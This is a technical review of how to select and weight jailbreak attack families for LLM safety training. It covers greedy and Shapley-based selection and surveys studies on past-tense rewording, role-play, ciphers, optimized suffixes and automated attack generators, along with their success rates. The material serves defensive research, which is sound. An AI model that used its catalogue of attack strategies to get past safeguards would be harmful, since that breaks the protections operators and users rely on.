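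Chi and colleagues relate the quality of such rankings to curvature. For a submodular v, this is one minus the smallest ratio, across attacks, of the value an attack adds to all the others to its value alone. Curvature is 0 if each attack adds the same amount whatever else is in the set, and near 1 if some attack adds almost nothing once all the others are included. Their analysis shows how far selection by score can fall short as curvature rises. In the example of ten independent attacks, the curvature is about 0.998 and the ranking is still perfect. High curvature therefore means the ranking may be poor, but it fails only when some attacks overlap more than others.

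A developer can check for this with a few measurements. If v depends only on a total, and A on its own is better than C on its own, then A must be at least as good as C when each is combined with B. In the invented example, A is better on its own (0.40 against 0.15), but C is better when combined with B (0.58 against 0.42). No fixed ranking can be right in both cases, however the developer calculates it.

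Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, use Shapley values without simply adding them up. They argue that a single score hides what each item is good at, and that a plain sum gives full credit for redundant contributions. Their method, NASH, calculates a separate Shapley value for each test example. It then combines the totals for each test example using a function that flattens as they grow, so further improvement on an example that the selected data already handle well adds little credit.

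The equivalent for jailbreaks would be to score every training attack separately against each test attack or request, much as in a transfer table, and favour sets that do not score poorly on any of them. Tian and colleagues report large improvements on ordinary machine-learning datasets. Their theory assumes that an item which helps on one test example never hurts on that example, whichever other items are in the training set. This assumption seems less safe for jailbreak training, since the effect of one attack can depend heavily on the others, as it did with paraphrases and continuous shifts.

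### Building the set one attack at a time

Greedy selection doesn't need a fixed ranking because it measures the candidates again after each choice. It starts from the empty set, measures v with each candidate added, keeps the best one, and repeats until the budget runs out. In the invented example, it first picks A, which adds 0.40. B would then add 0.02 and C would add 0.20, so it picks C. A and C are the best pair.

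Each step needs one defended system for every attack not yet chosen. To choose k attacks from n, the developer therefore measures

n + (n − 1) + … + (n − k + 1) = nk − k(k − 1)/2

values of v, or 10 + 9 + 8 + 7 = 34 for four attacks out of ten. The table compares this with the other methods. It leaves out the values for the undefended system and the full set, which don't affect any ranking.

| Method | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 100 |
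|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by gain alone | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Ranking by loss from the full set | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Greedy selection | 19 | 34 | 955 |
| Measuring every set of that size | 45 | 210 | about 17 trillion |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,022 | 1,022 | about 10³⁰ |

If v is submodular and adding an attack never lowers it, greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the gain of the best set of the same size. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978) proved this in *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions*, and Bian, Buhmann and colleagues (2017) state the conditions in *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications*.

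If the attacks greedy selection has chosen so far gain g less than the best set of k attacks, adding all k attacks from that set would close the gap. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each one separately must total at least g, so at least one of them adds g/k or more. Greedy selection picks an attack at least that good, so each step removes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap is left, which is 25% for two attacks and 32% for four, and approaches 1/e, or 37%, for large sets.

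The argument fails for complementary attacks because their separate gains can add up to less than the gap. In the earlier example of two items that score 0 alone and 1 together, the gap is 1 but both gains are zero, so greedy selection gives no basis for choosing either.

Bian and colleagues measure how far a function is from submodular with the submodularity ratio γ. This is the largest number such that, whatever attacks are already in the set, the gains from adding each attack in a group separately sum to at least γ times the gain from adding the whole group. A submodular function has γ = 1. Greedy selection achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best possible gain, or somewhat more if each attack keeps some of its gain as others are added. The guarantee falls to zero as γ does.

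In the invented example, B and C gain a total of 0.53 when added separately and 0.58 when added together. This is the worst case, so γ is 0.91 and the guarantee is 60%. The strongest synergy in the *MixAT* tests gives a much weaker guarantee. If v is one minus the worst-case rate, continuous shifts gained 0.175 on Qwen2.5-32B, paraphrases gained nothing, and the two together gained 0.925. For any v with these values, γ is at most 0.19, so the guarantee is under 20%.

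Greedy selection could still find that pair. It would choose continuous shifts if no other attack had a larger gain, and paraphrases would then have a large marginal value. It misses pairs in which neither attack alone has a large enough gain to be chosen first.

Bai and Bilmes (2018), in *Greed is Still Good*, study values that are the sum of a submodular part and a supermodular part. They give training data as an example, since data points can duplicate each other or be useful only in combination. For these functions, greedy selection has a guarantee that weakens as the supermodular part becomes more pronounced, and disappears when some item contributes nothing to that part on its own. They also show that no efficient method can guarantee any fixed share of the best value for every such function, unless many problems that computer scientists believe to be hard are in fact easy. A developer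 would need to know the two parts separately to calculate the guarantee, but tests of a defended model measure only their sum.

*Constrained Monotone Function Maximization and the Supermodular Degree* (2014) instead uses an attack's supermodular degree, which is the number of other attacks that can raise its marginal value. A greedy method can keep a guarantee if this number is small for every attack. However, the count ignores the size of each synergy, so 0.01 matters as much as 0.75. The approach still suggests a practical change to greedy selection. If a transfer table shows that two attacks protect against different columns, the developer can include the pair as a single candidate, which takes one more run.

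These theorems matter most for long lists. With ten attacks, a developer who wants two can measure all 45 pairs and needs no guarantee.

### Success rate and training value

Zhou and colleagues call their selection method A-MESS, short for minimal effective attack-subset selection. One version is greedy, and the other learns to predict v from a sample of sets. They tested different parts of the argument on three small open models, with the ten families listed at the start.

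| Model | Defence | Purpose of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | In-context | Compare success rates with single-family values |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Adversarial training | Predict v for sets not yet tried |
| Ministral-3-8B | In-context | Choose sets of two and four attacks |

The Llama test ranked the families once by success rate against the undefended model and once by training value, v, after a defence built on that family alone. The Spearman rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.215, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Optimized suffixes had the highest success rate, 62%, but ranked seventh in training value. Refusal suppression, which succeeded 27% of the time, ranked first, and role-play, which never succeeded, ranked second.

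Role-play had a success rate of zero on the current model, so a developer who kept only attacks that work would have discarded it. Yet training on examples of refused role-play made the model much safer against other attacked requests. Role-play ranked ninth of ten families by success rate, so at least one other family must also have had a rate of zero.

The ranks exaggerate the differences in value, however. The first family scored 0.904, role-play 0.890 and the seventh 0.846. On a test of 100 requests, the gap between first and seventh would be about six requests, and repeating the experiment could easily reorder the families in between. The correlation of 0.215 is also imprecise because it rests on only ten families. By the usual approximation, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7. The result therefore shows that success rate can be a very poor guide to a particular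 attack's value, but it does not establish how good a guide it is in general.

The high scores may instead reflect a general tendency to refuse. In this test v measures only the reduction in successful attacks, so a model that refused everything would score very well. Any example of a refused request in the prompt may push the model towards refusing, which is how the original in-context defence worked, using plain requests with no attack. Most of role-play's 0.890 may therefore come from the refusals in its examples, and little from the role-play itself. A control with plain refused requests would separate the two effects, and subtracting its score from each family's would show what that family adds as an attack.

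### Selection when the best set is known

To measure how close a method comes to the best possible set, Zhou and colleagues needed to know the value of every set. They made up 90 value functions, or landscapes, with 20 imaginary attacks each, and calculated v for all 1,048,576 sets in every one. They used three recipes, each for 30 landscapes. The first adds up a strength for each attack, the second gives higher values to sets whose attacks cover different parts of an abstract space, and the third starts from a random potential for each attack and varies it from set to set. All 90 landscapes also have diminishing gains, a small bonus for variety, and negative or positive interactions between pairs of attacks.

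They report how much of the distance between a random set and the best set each method covers, as a percentage.

| Method | 1 attack | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top gains alone | 100.0 | 53.1 | 46.7 | 37.8 | 31.5 |
| Top losses from the full set | 34.0 | 36.5 | 44.8 | 57.3 | 63.8 |
| Top exact Shapley values | 65.4 | 61.1 | 67.0 | 68.5 | 69.3 |
| Greedy selection | 100.0 | 85.5 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 82.7 |
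| Search with the learned model | 59.8 | 73.2 | 74.5 | 79.8 | 84.5 |

The first two rows move in opposite directions as the set grows. The gain alone measures what an attack adds to an empty set, so it is perfect for choosing one attack and gets steadily worse for larger sets. The loss from the full set measures what an attack adds when all the others are present, so it improves. The Shapley value averages over sets of all sizes and does moderately well at every size. Greedy selection measures what each attack adds to the set it would join, and it stays above 82% throughout.

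The gaps are smaller when measured in v itself. For nine attacks, random sets average 0.666, sets of the attacks with the highest Shapley values 0.816, greedily selected sets 0.845 and the best sets 0.885. A developer who already had good Shapley values would gain 0.029 by switching to greedy selection, or 0.048 for three attacks.

Zhou and colleagues built overlap and synergy into the landscapes and chose how strong to make them, so the results are not evidence that real jailbreak attacks are redundant. If a set's value had been only the sum of its items' strengths, all three rankings would have found the best sets. The experiment confirms what the theory already implied, that ranking goes wrong when items interact to this degree, and it indicates how large the loss might be.

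### Selection on a real model

Zhou and colleagues chose sets of real attacks only in the Ministral test. In this test, v includes over-refusal with a weight of 0.2, and the undefended model scores 0.1960. Their results list the attacks by number, from 0 to 9.

| Method | Two attacks | v | Four attacks | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sets (mean of five) | – | 0.6183 | – | 0.5342 |
| Highest success rates | 1, 8 | 0.5716 | 1, 2, 3, 8 | 0.8613 |
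| Largest gains alone | 2, 4 | 0.5379 | 0, 2, 4, 5 | 0.5448 |
| Largest losses from the full set | 2, 8 | 0.6447 | 2, 7, 8, 9 | 0.5616 |
| Greedy and learned model | 1, 2 | 0.8539 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 0.9397 |

Both versions of A-MESS chose the same sets, which scored highest by a wide margin for two attacks and by a smaller margin for four.

The row for gains alone contains the best evidence of redundancy. Attacks 0, 2, 4 and 5 are the four most valuable by themselves, but once 2 and 4 are in the prompt, adding 0 and 5 raises v only from 0.5379 to 0.5448. The ceiling effect can't explain this, since v could still have risen by more than 0.4, and other sets of four reached 0.86 and 0.94. A fall of 3.5 percentage points in over-refusal would account for the entire increase of 0.0069, with no gain in resistance to attacks.

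Attacks 1 and 2 make a better starting point, and the choice of attacks to add to them matters. Adding 3 and 8 raises v from 0.8539 to 0.8613, while adding 3 and 6 raises it to 0.9397. Both larger sets contain attacks 1, 2 and 3, so adding attack 6 to those three gives a v 0.078 higher than adding attack 8. The gain of only 0.0074 from adding 3 and 8 could mean that both are redundant, or that one raises v and the other lowers it. Distinguishing these cases requires the value of the set {1, 2, 3}.

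Zhou and colleagues don't report the interactions between pairs on real models, but their table allows a comparison between two of them. Attack 1 isn't among the top four by gain alone, so its value by itself can't exceed that of attack 4. Alongside attack 2, however, attack 1 gives 0.8539 and attack 4 only 0.5379. Subtracting one interaction from the other, the terms for attack 2 and the undefended model cancel:

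interaction(1, 2) − interaction(2, 4) = 0.8539 − 0.5379 + v({4}) − v({1}) ≥ 0.316.

This is a large difference on a scale from 0 to 1. Either attack 4 overlaps heavily with attack 2, or attacks 1 and 2 strengthen each other, or both. We would need the single-family values for Ministral to tell which. Unless attacks 1 and 4 were tied on their own, their order also reverses when attack 2 is added to each, so by the swap test above, no fixed ranking could have been right for choosing both one attack and two. That reversal is only as reliable as the single-family values, which may be close together, as they were on Llama. The difference of 0.316 between the pairs doesn't depend on those values being far apart.

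Value-based scores did worse than the argument of Zhou and colleagues would suggest. For four attacks, the ranking by success rate reached 0.8613, far above the rankings by gain alone and by loss from the full set, and it contained three of the four attacks in the winning set. For two attacks, it did slightly worse than the average random pair. A developer without the resources to measure sets would have done better on this model with success rates than with either of these value-based scores, at least when choosing four attacks. The table doesn't include Shapley values.

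The random baseline is also imprecise, because Zhou and colleagues averaged only five of the 45 possible pairs and five of the 210 possible sets of four. If random pairs vary as much as the four named pairs in the table, the mean of five has a standard error of about 0.06. The pair with the highest success rates differs from the random mean by 0.047, less than one standard error, while attacks 1 and 2 have an advantage of 0.236, about four standard errors.

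Greedy selection picks the set with the highest measured v, and the table reports that same measurement. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be high partly by luck, so a fresh test would probably give somewhat less than 0.8539 and 0.9397. This matters little for the best pair, which leads by 0.21, but more for the best set of four, which leads by 0.078.

The guarantee for greedy selection also doesn't apply here. It requires that an extra attack never lower v, but adding attacks 7 and 9 to 2 and 8 lowered it. A developer should therefore stop adding attacks before reaching the budget if every remaining attack has a negative marginal value.

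All of these sets were for in-context defence. A prompt has limited room, and each new family either lengthens it or leaves fewer examples for the others. Some of the apparent overlap between attacks may come from this competition for space, which would work differently in fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues used adversarial training only in the Qwen test of whether v can be predicted, and didn't report how well their selected sets perform there.

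### Predicting the value of untried sets

The learned version of A-MESS replaces most of the measurements with predictions. The developer measures v for a sample of sets, trains a small model (the surrogate) to predict v from the list of attacks in a set, and searches the predictions for the best set of the required size. The predictions can also replace measured values of v in the Shapley formula, which would otherwise require measuring every set.

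Zhou and colleagues tested the surrogate on Qwen2.5-7B using measured values for 300 attack sets, with each value coming from an adversarially trained model. They trained the surrogate on some of the sets and tested it on the rest.

| Sets used for training | Mean absolute error | Share of variance explained | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.078 | 0.779 | 0.893 |
| 100 | 0.071 | 0.817 | 0.914 |
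| 150 | 0.066 | 0.828 | 0.917 |
| 200 | 0.067 | 0.825 | 0.917 |

The surrogate stops improving after about 150 sets, and the paper concludes that roughly 200 are enough for practical use. Since 50 sets give a rank correlation of 0.893, a developer might well use fewer.

These predictions are good enough to separate strong sets from weak ones, but not to establish that an attack is redundant. A redundant attack changes v by perhaps 0.01, and the average error is more than six times that. Even the difference between the best and second-best sets of four on Ministral, 0.078, is barely larger than the typical error on Qwen. Errors for two similar sets may partly cancel, but the reported figures don't show by how much. It makes sense for a developer to use a surrogate to produce a shortlist, then measure its members directly.

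For ten attacks, it is doubtful that the surrogate usefully reduces the number of runs. Measuring every set of four takes 210 runs, barely more than the surrogate's 200, and finds the best set with no prediction error. Measuring every pair takes 45 runs, and choosing four attacks by greedy selection takes 34. The surrogate becomes useful with longer lists, or when a developer wants to try many budgets and weightings of v on the same measurements. In the synthetic landscapes, with 20 attacks, it did better than greedy selection only for sets of nine, where greedy selection needs 144 values. For a single attack, it covered only 60% of the distance to the best, while 20 direct measurements would have been certain to find the best one.

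### What the runs cost

The time a run takes depends mostly on the size of the training set. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the fine-tuning time for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on three safety datasets, in hours on one Nvidia H20 processor. The last two columns show these times multiplied by the number of runs.

| Training data | One run | 34 runs | 200 runs |
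|---|---|---|---|
| Their own set of 2,400 examples | 0.99 | 34 | 198 |
| TRIDENT (19,000 to 26,000 examples) | 11.5 | 391 | 2,300 |
| WildJailbreak (262,000 examples) | 289.2 | 9,833 | 57,840 |

On a machine with eight of these processors, greedy selection takes about four hours with the smallest dataset and seven weeks with the largest. The 200 runs for a surrogate take about a day with the smallest and ten months with the largest. Testing adds to these times, and with optimized suffixes it may take up most of the total. *MixAT* gives a rate of one day per model for 40 requests, so testing 34 models would take more than a month on one processor. In-context defence involves no training, so only the tests take time.

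Searching with small training sets and training only the final model on a large one would save most of the time needed, provided that attacks keep their relative value as the data grow. Li and colleagues have relevant results for whole datasets, though not for attacks. They trained Llama and Qwen models on random samples of 2,400 examples from each of TRIDENT's two parts and from WildJailbreak, and again on the complete datasets. In five of the six comparisons, the average share of safe answers to harmful requests differed by no more than 2.4 percentage points between the sample and the complete data. The exception was WildJailbreak on Llama, with 82.3% for the sample and 89.3% for the complete set. The three datasets ranked in the same order on Llama, but TRIDENT's two parts, which had similar scores, swapped places on Qwen. Small runs can evidently be used to distinguish a good source of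 data from a poor one, but they are less reliable when sources are nearly tied.

Attacks also differ in price, so choosing a set under a money budget requires a different rule from choosing a fixed number of attacks. The developer can divide each attack's marginal value by its cost and repeatedly buy the one with the highest ratio, but should then compare the final set with the best single attack that fits the budget. Without this comparison, the developer may buy a cheap attack and have too little money left for a much more valuable one. For example, with a budget of 10, an attack that adds 0.05 for a cost of 1 has a better ratio (0.05) than one that adds 0.40 for a cost of 10 (0.04), but buying it first makes the more valuable attack unaffordable.

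Li and colleagues select requests without measuring v. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, some with a recognizable meaning, such as financial fraud or biological weapons. A feature counts as safety-related if it is active more often on harmful requests than on ordinary ones. Greedy selection then picks the request that adds the most new safety features per word. Dividing by length keeps it from favouring long prompts, which activate more features.

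To test the selection rule, they used five methods to draw sets of 1,200 examples from one part of TRIDENT, then trained a Llama model on each set. The columns show the percentage of unsafe answers, and the mean covers all six tests.

| Selection | First jailbreak test | Second jailbreak test | Mean of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24.3 | 19.7 | 13.1 |
| Fewest features | 26.4 | 21.8 | 13.2 |
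| One per cluster of similar requests | 24.4 | 17.8 | 12.2 |
| Most new features | 16.9 | 11.8 | 10.9 |
| Most new features per word | 17.3 | 10.0 | 8.9 |

Covering more features clearly beat random selection, and at about 11 milliseconds per example, the selection takes minutes for the entire dataset. However, choosing examples to cover as few features as possible (second row) did about as well as random selection on average and better on three of the six tests. This complicates the explanation, because minimizing coverage should have made results substantially worse if coverage were what matters.

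The number of features covered is a submodular function, so the 63% guarantee holds for the rule that counts new features. However, the guarantee applies only to feature coverage, not to v. The rule that divides by length lacks this guarantee but still produced the safer model. Coverage is therefore best used like the screens on the undefended model, to shorten a long list enough that measuring defended systems becomes practical.

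## Dividing the training data among attacks

After choosing a set of attacks, developers must decide how many training examples to make from each. A training set of 1,000 attacked requests could favour breadth, with 100 examples from each of ten attack families, or depth, with 500 from each of two. The function v(S) takes only the list of attacks as input, so two developers can train on the same S, divide the data differently and measure different values.

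Many papers recommend "diverse" attacks for safety training, but few hold the amount of data fixed, and the term's meaning varies between papers.

### Four kinds of diversity

A training set can vary in

- harmful topic, such as fraud, weapons or harassment
- wording, when it phrases similar requests in many ways
- attack family, such as role-play or encoding
- failure mode, the weakness that lets the attack through.

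A thousand role-play prompts about a hundred crimes are diverse in topic and wording, but they belong to one attack family and may exploit a single failure mode. A developer can judge topic, wording and family by reading the prompts, but has to run experiments on the model to count the failure modes.

Automatic measures of diversity usually convert each prompt into a sentence embedding, which is a list of numbers, and compare the embeddings. This mostly captures topic and wording, so the result can differ greatly from a count of tactics. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports that the successful attacks AutoDAN found on Vicuna had an average similarity of 0.969, where 1 means identical, while PAIR's averaged 0.530. Yet AutoDAN's attacks contained 36 distinct tactics and PAIR's only 27. AutoDAN starts from jailbreaks that people wrote, which probably combine many tactics in a long text that changes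 little from one request to the next. A developer who selected data by embedding distance would prefer PAIR's collection, although it covers fewer tactics.

### Depth from a single example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for depth. It assumes that new jailbreaks will keep appearing after release, and examines how well a developer can block a whole strategy after seeing one successful example of it.

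They tested six strategies. Besides PAIR and ciphers, these were hiding a request in a table or script to complete, asking the model to add a warning instead of refusing, filling the prompt with examples of harmful answers, and leading up to the request over several turns. For each observed example, a language model wrote imitations that used the same strategy to ask for other harmful things, a step the researchers call proliferation. They made 1,000 attempts per strategy, then fine-tuned a classifier on the 5,000 to 6,000 resulting jailbreaks and an equal number of harmless prompts.

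The success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same kinds, averaged over three protected chatbots, and by a factor of more than 15 on altered versions. One altered version used Morse code instead of the ciphers seen in training, and another added an encoding to the multi-turn attack.

The classifier decides whether to block a prompt before it reaches the chatbot, and the chatbot's own refusals don't change. The result is therefore weaker evidence about safety training than its large factors make it seem. A classifier makes only one judgement, and its training doesn't have to preserve any conversational ability. Peng and colleagues could also adjust the classifier's threshold after training so that the system blocked as many harmless prompts as before, whereas a chatbot's refusals have no comparable setting.

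One of their experiments does separate variety from quantity. When they made fewer imitations, they repeated the available examples until the dataset was as large as one built from 1,000 attempts. Attacks succeeded 12% of the time after training on repeated copies of the single observed example of each strategy, and about 1.3% of the time after training on the full set of imitations. Since the datasets were the same size, the improvement came from variety.

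That variety was in topic and wording, which each imitation changed while keeping the strategy. The number of strategies stayed at six, and every test attack, including the altered versions, used one of them. The experiment therefore supports making many different examples of each attack, but it doesn't show whether a developer should make them instead of covering a seventh strategy.

The benefit of training on many wordings of an attack also depends on what the defence learns from them. Another defence in the study had a language model write text-matching rules from the same imitations. After one example, these rules cut the success rate of the original strategies more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on the altered versions than the fine-tuned classifier did.

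### A narrow gap closed with 394 examples

Evidence from a chatbot's own refusals also supports targeted depth. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used a language model to rewrite harmful requests as questions about the past, with up to 20 attempts per request. The success rate on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o rose from 1% for direct requests to 88%. It rose from 23% to 98% on R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues had trained for thousands of steps against a more sophisticated attack, optimized suffixes.

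To close the gap, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, mixed with different amounts of ordinary conversation. They tested the models on 50 other harmful requests and counted how often they refused 100 harmless requests on the same topics. The numbers of ordinary conversations in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

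| Refusals as a share of the training data | Ordinary conversations | Past-tense attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | about 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | about 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | about 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | about 900 | 0% | 61% |

Every row includes the same 394 refusals. They were enough to stop the attack almost completely in three of the four mixtures, and the 2% in one of these is a single test request. A developer who knows about a gap this narrow can close it with few examples.

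The study doesn't compare breadth with depth, because every mixture contains the same family and the same number of attacks. It tests the fine-tuned models on direct and past-tense requests. It would be useful to also test future-tense questions, which succeeded 25% of the time on the original GPT-3.5 Turbo. If they also failed after the fine-tuning, the model would have learned something broader than to refuse harmful questions about the past.

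### Generating diverse attacks for training

The case for breadth starts from the fact that a language model trained by reinforcement learning to produce successful attacks tends to settle on one prompt that works and repeat it. *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) instead trains the attacker as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to produce each prompt with probability proportional to its reward. If one prompt has a reward of 0.9 and another 0.6, the GFlowNet should produce the first 1.5 times as often, whereas an attacker that only maximizes reward would end up producing just the first.

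The reward for a prompt x is

R(x) = exp( (1/β) E[log p(harmful | x, y)] ) × p₀(x)^(1/γ).

Here y is the target model's answer, E averages over several answers, p(harmful | x, y) is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer is harmful, and p₀(x) is the probability that an untrained copy of the attacker assigns to the prompt. The last factor favours natural text over gibberish. The constants β and γ set the balance between harmfulness and naturalness, and the training is sensitive to them. Lee and colleagues therefore add a second stage, in which they collect the prompts that scored well on both criteria and train a fresh attacker to imitate them all equally.

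The researchers fine-tuned six copies of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, each to refuse 1,024 prompts from a different attacker. The copy trained on prompts from the researchers' own attacker best resisted the other attackers that used reinforcement learning, while none of the other copies could resist the researchers' attacker.

Every copy trained on 1,024 prompts, but the number of working attacks among them varied. About 85% of the two-stage attacker's prompts, or roughly 870, succeeded on the original Gemma-2B. Four of the other attackers produced about 190, 120, 40 and zero working attacks. The remaining attacker succeeded 98% of the time, but with almost the same prompt every time. The comparison shows that 870 varied, working attacks make better training data than one prompt repeated or many prompts that mostly fail. Separating the effect of diversity from that of effectiveness would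 require a set of 870 working attacks with moderate variety.

The prompts also vary mainly in topic and wording. The published examples are direct requests, such as one for a plan to disrupt a pharmacy. Lee and colleagues leave attacks that add a suffix to a given request for future work. Their result is therefore weak evidence for including more attack families.

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) uses a search designed to cover many attack styles. Its archive is a grid of 100 cells, each for one combination of a harmful topic and an attack style. A language model repeatedly rewrites prompts from the archive to fit other cells, and a new prompt replaces the old one in its cell if it gets a more harmful answer.

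Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot on 12 of these archives, or 1,200 prompts, lowered the success rate on three held-out archives from 92% to 0.3%. When the researchers ran the search again on the fine-tuned model, 39% of the new prompts succeeded. This is still a large improvement, but much smaller than the one on the held-out archives. The experiment can't show how much of it came from the variety of styles and how much from the number of examples, because the researchers didn't train a second model on 1,200 prompts in a single style.

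The search also shows why a developer can't get breadth by collecting the most successful attacks. With a filter against near-copies, 92% of the prompts in the archive succeeded. Without the filter, 99% succeeded, but the search reused its best prompts in many cells of the archive, so a measure of shared wording nearly doubled, from 0.42 to 0.79.

### Counting distinct attacks

Kwon and colleagues' 2026 successor to the GFlowNet method allows a comparison of several sources of training data. The older GFlowNet succeeded only 0.03% of the time against a model trained on the new generator's attacks. The table shows how well training on each source protected against the new generator. The tests sampled 1,024 attacks from each source. A "distinct" attack is a cluster of successful prompts with similar sentence embeddings.

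| Source of the training attacks | Its success rate on the original model | Distinct successful attacks | New generator's success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet of Lee and colleagues | 93.8% | 18 | 22.5% |
| Jailbreak-R1, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning | 7.4% | 75 | 56.3% |
| *Rainbow Teaming* | 66.1% | 33 | 83.2% |
| The new generator itself | 92.6% | 134 | 0.8% |

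The new generator succeeded 92.6% of the time before any of this training. The result of training on its own prompts is expected, since the training and test prompts come from the same source. Among the other three sources, the one with the fewest distinct attacks gave the most protection. That source is also the most closely related to the new generator, which may explain the result better than its variety or success rate.

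The archive's grid of topics and styles gave the least protection, possibly because a fixed grid contains no attacks outside its categories. If so, a training set could cover every category in a developer's taxonomy and still miss most of the attacks a new attacker finds. But the sources differ in many other ways, including the strength of the underlying language models, so the table can't isolate the effect of breadth.

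### Holding the requests fixed

*TRIDENT* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the TRIDENT datasets that Li and colleagues sampled, comes closest to a controlled test of breadth. It varies wording, topic and attack technique separately, each time fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on a narrower set and a wider one.

To narrow the wording, they either rewrote the requests in simpler vocabulary or selected requests that resembled one another, and trained on 3,000 examples in each case. The average attack success rate over seven tests was 27% without safety training, 19% with either narrow set and 12% with the original wording. Selecting similar requests may also have narrowed the range of topics, but simplifying the vocabulary should have left that range much the same.

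To test the effect of topic, they compared training on requests from two categories of harm with training on requests from all 14. The model trained on two categories did somewhat better on those two and worse on the rest. One would expect this trade-off if refusals transfer only partly between topics.

To compare techniques, they trained on three versions of the same requests: one entirely in the past tense, one entirely rewritten by ReNeLLM (which paraphrases a request and hides it in another task), and one that used a mixture of six techniques. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with means calculated from the published results.

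| Training | Past-tense test | Persona test | Mean of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 41 | 44 | 36.9 |
| Past tense only | 12 | 49 | 23.9 |
| ReNeLLM only | 20 | 36 | 19.9 |
| Six techniques mixed | 3 | 9 | 10.0 |

The mixture did best even on the past-tense test, although only some of its examples were in the past tense. On its face, this strongly favors breadth, since concentrating on one attack gave worse results on the one test that should have suited it.

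However, Wu and colleagues built the mixture in a way that weakens the comparison. They picked one of the six rewritten versions of each request at random and used it only if it got past Llama-3.1-8B, and they describe no such filter for the narrow sets. On Llama-3-8B, one of the other models they attacked, the six techniques succeeded between 27% and 42% of the time separately, and the mixture succeeded 81% of the time. Without a filter, a random mixture would have succeeded between 27% and 42% of the time. Wu and colleagues credit the higher rate to combining techniques, but the filter seems a more likely cause.

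The experiment therefore keeps the requests the same but changes both the breadth and the strength of the attacks. Applying the same filter to the past-tense and ReNeLLM sets would show whether breadth or strength mattered. The persona test also favours the mixture because the mixture includes persona attacks as one of its six components, and the past-tense set has none.

*Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) varies the answers rather than the attacks. It samples many answers to each prompt, looks for harmful ones that differ from one another, and trains the model away from them. Attack success fell from 75% to 24%, compared with 36% when the answers came from ordinary random sampling. The paper attributes the difference to wider coverage of failure modes. But searching for unusual answers may also find more harmful ones, so the larger amount of training data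 could explain part of the difference.

### Where depth runs out

As a developer adds examples of one attack, a growing share of them may be versions that hardly ever work. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried each attacked prompt 64 times on the model being trained and ranked the prompts by how often they succeeded. For an 8-billion-parameter model, 2,388 prompts succeeded at least once. In the lower half of the ranking, 76% succeeded no more than three times in 64, and 39% succeeded exactly once. Results for a 3-billion-parameter model were almost the same.

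The paper concludes that training on the lower half adds almost no adversarial signal. So the developer in the opening example might have 500 examples of a family but only 250 that expose a real weakness, and could replace the other 250 with examples of a new family.

A low success rate is only an indirect sign of low training value, as the role-play results in the tests by Zhou and colleagues showed. When room is needed for another family, it makes sense to replace examples that rarely succeed, but a developer should check the effect on v before deleting the last examples of a family.

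### Interference between attacks

Training on a wider mix of attacks can weaken protection against one of them in two ways. The training data may include fewer examples of that attack (dilution), or examples of another attack may teach the model something that makes the first attack more successful (conflict). Adding more data fixes dilution but may make conflict worse.

Conflict occurs in image classifiers, as Kang and colleagues found with elastic warping. The evidence for language models is more scattered. In the table above, past-tense training raised the success rate of persona attacks from 44% to 49%, a small change that may be noise. In *MixAT*, training one Qwen model only on paraphrases raised AutoDAN's success rate by much more.

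These results come from training on one attack alone, so they don't show that the harm persists in a mixture. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports results from training on two kinds of harmful data, separately and together, always with refusals as the answers and no harmless counterparts.

| Harmful examples in training | Direct requests answered | Success of jailbreaks from the same generator | Success of jailbreaks from another collection |
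|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests only | 5.0% | 58.2% | 49.3% |
| Jailbreaks only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% |
| Both | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% |

The combined model kept nearly all the protection of each narrower model and did better than both on jailbreaks from other sources. These results show no sign of serious conflict between the two kinds of training data. They don't rule out dilution, because the second kind was apparently added without removing any of the first.

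A developer can distinguish dilution from conflict with one extra training run. Suppose resistance to role-play attacks drops when encoded attacks replace half of the role-play examples. The developer then trains again with the original number of role-play examples plus the encoded ones. If resistance recovers, dilution caused the drop. If it stays low, the two attacks conflict and may need separate defences, such as a classifier for encoded text.

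Small changes in the proportions may not matter much, since the standard *MixAT* method kept a low average worst-case rate across a wide range of paraphrase shares.

### Over-refusal as a cost of added safety data

Refusal data can make a model less useful when it is mixed with too little harmless data. In the past-tense experiment, models trained on the same 394 refusals refused 6% of harmless requests when the training data also included about 19,300 ordinary conversations, and 61% when it included about 900. A developer who adds attack families without adding harmless data also raises the proportion of refusals, and so risks making the model refuse more harmless requests.

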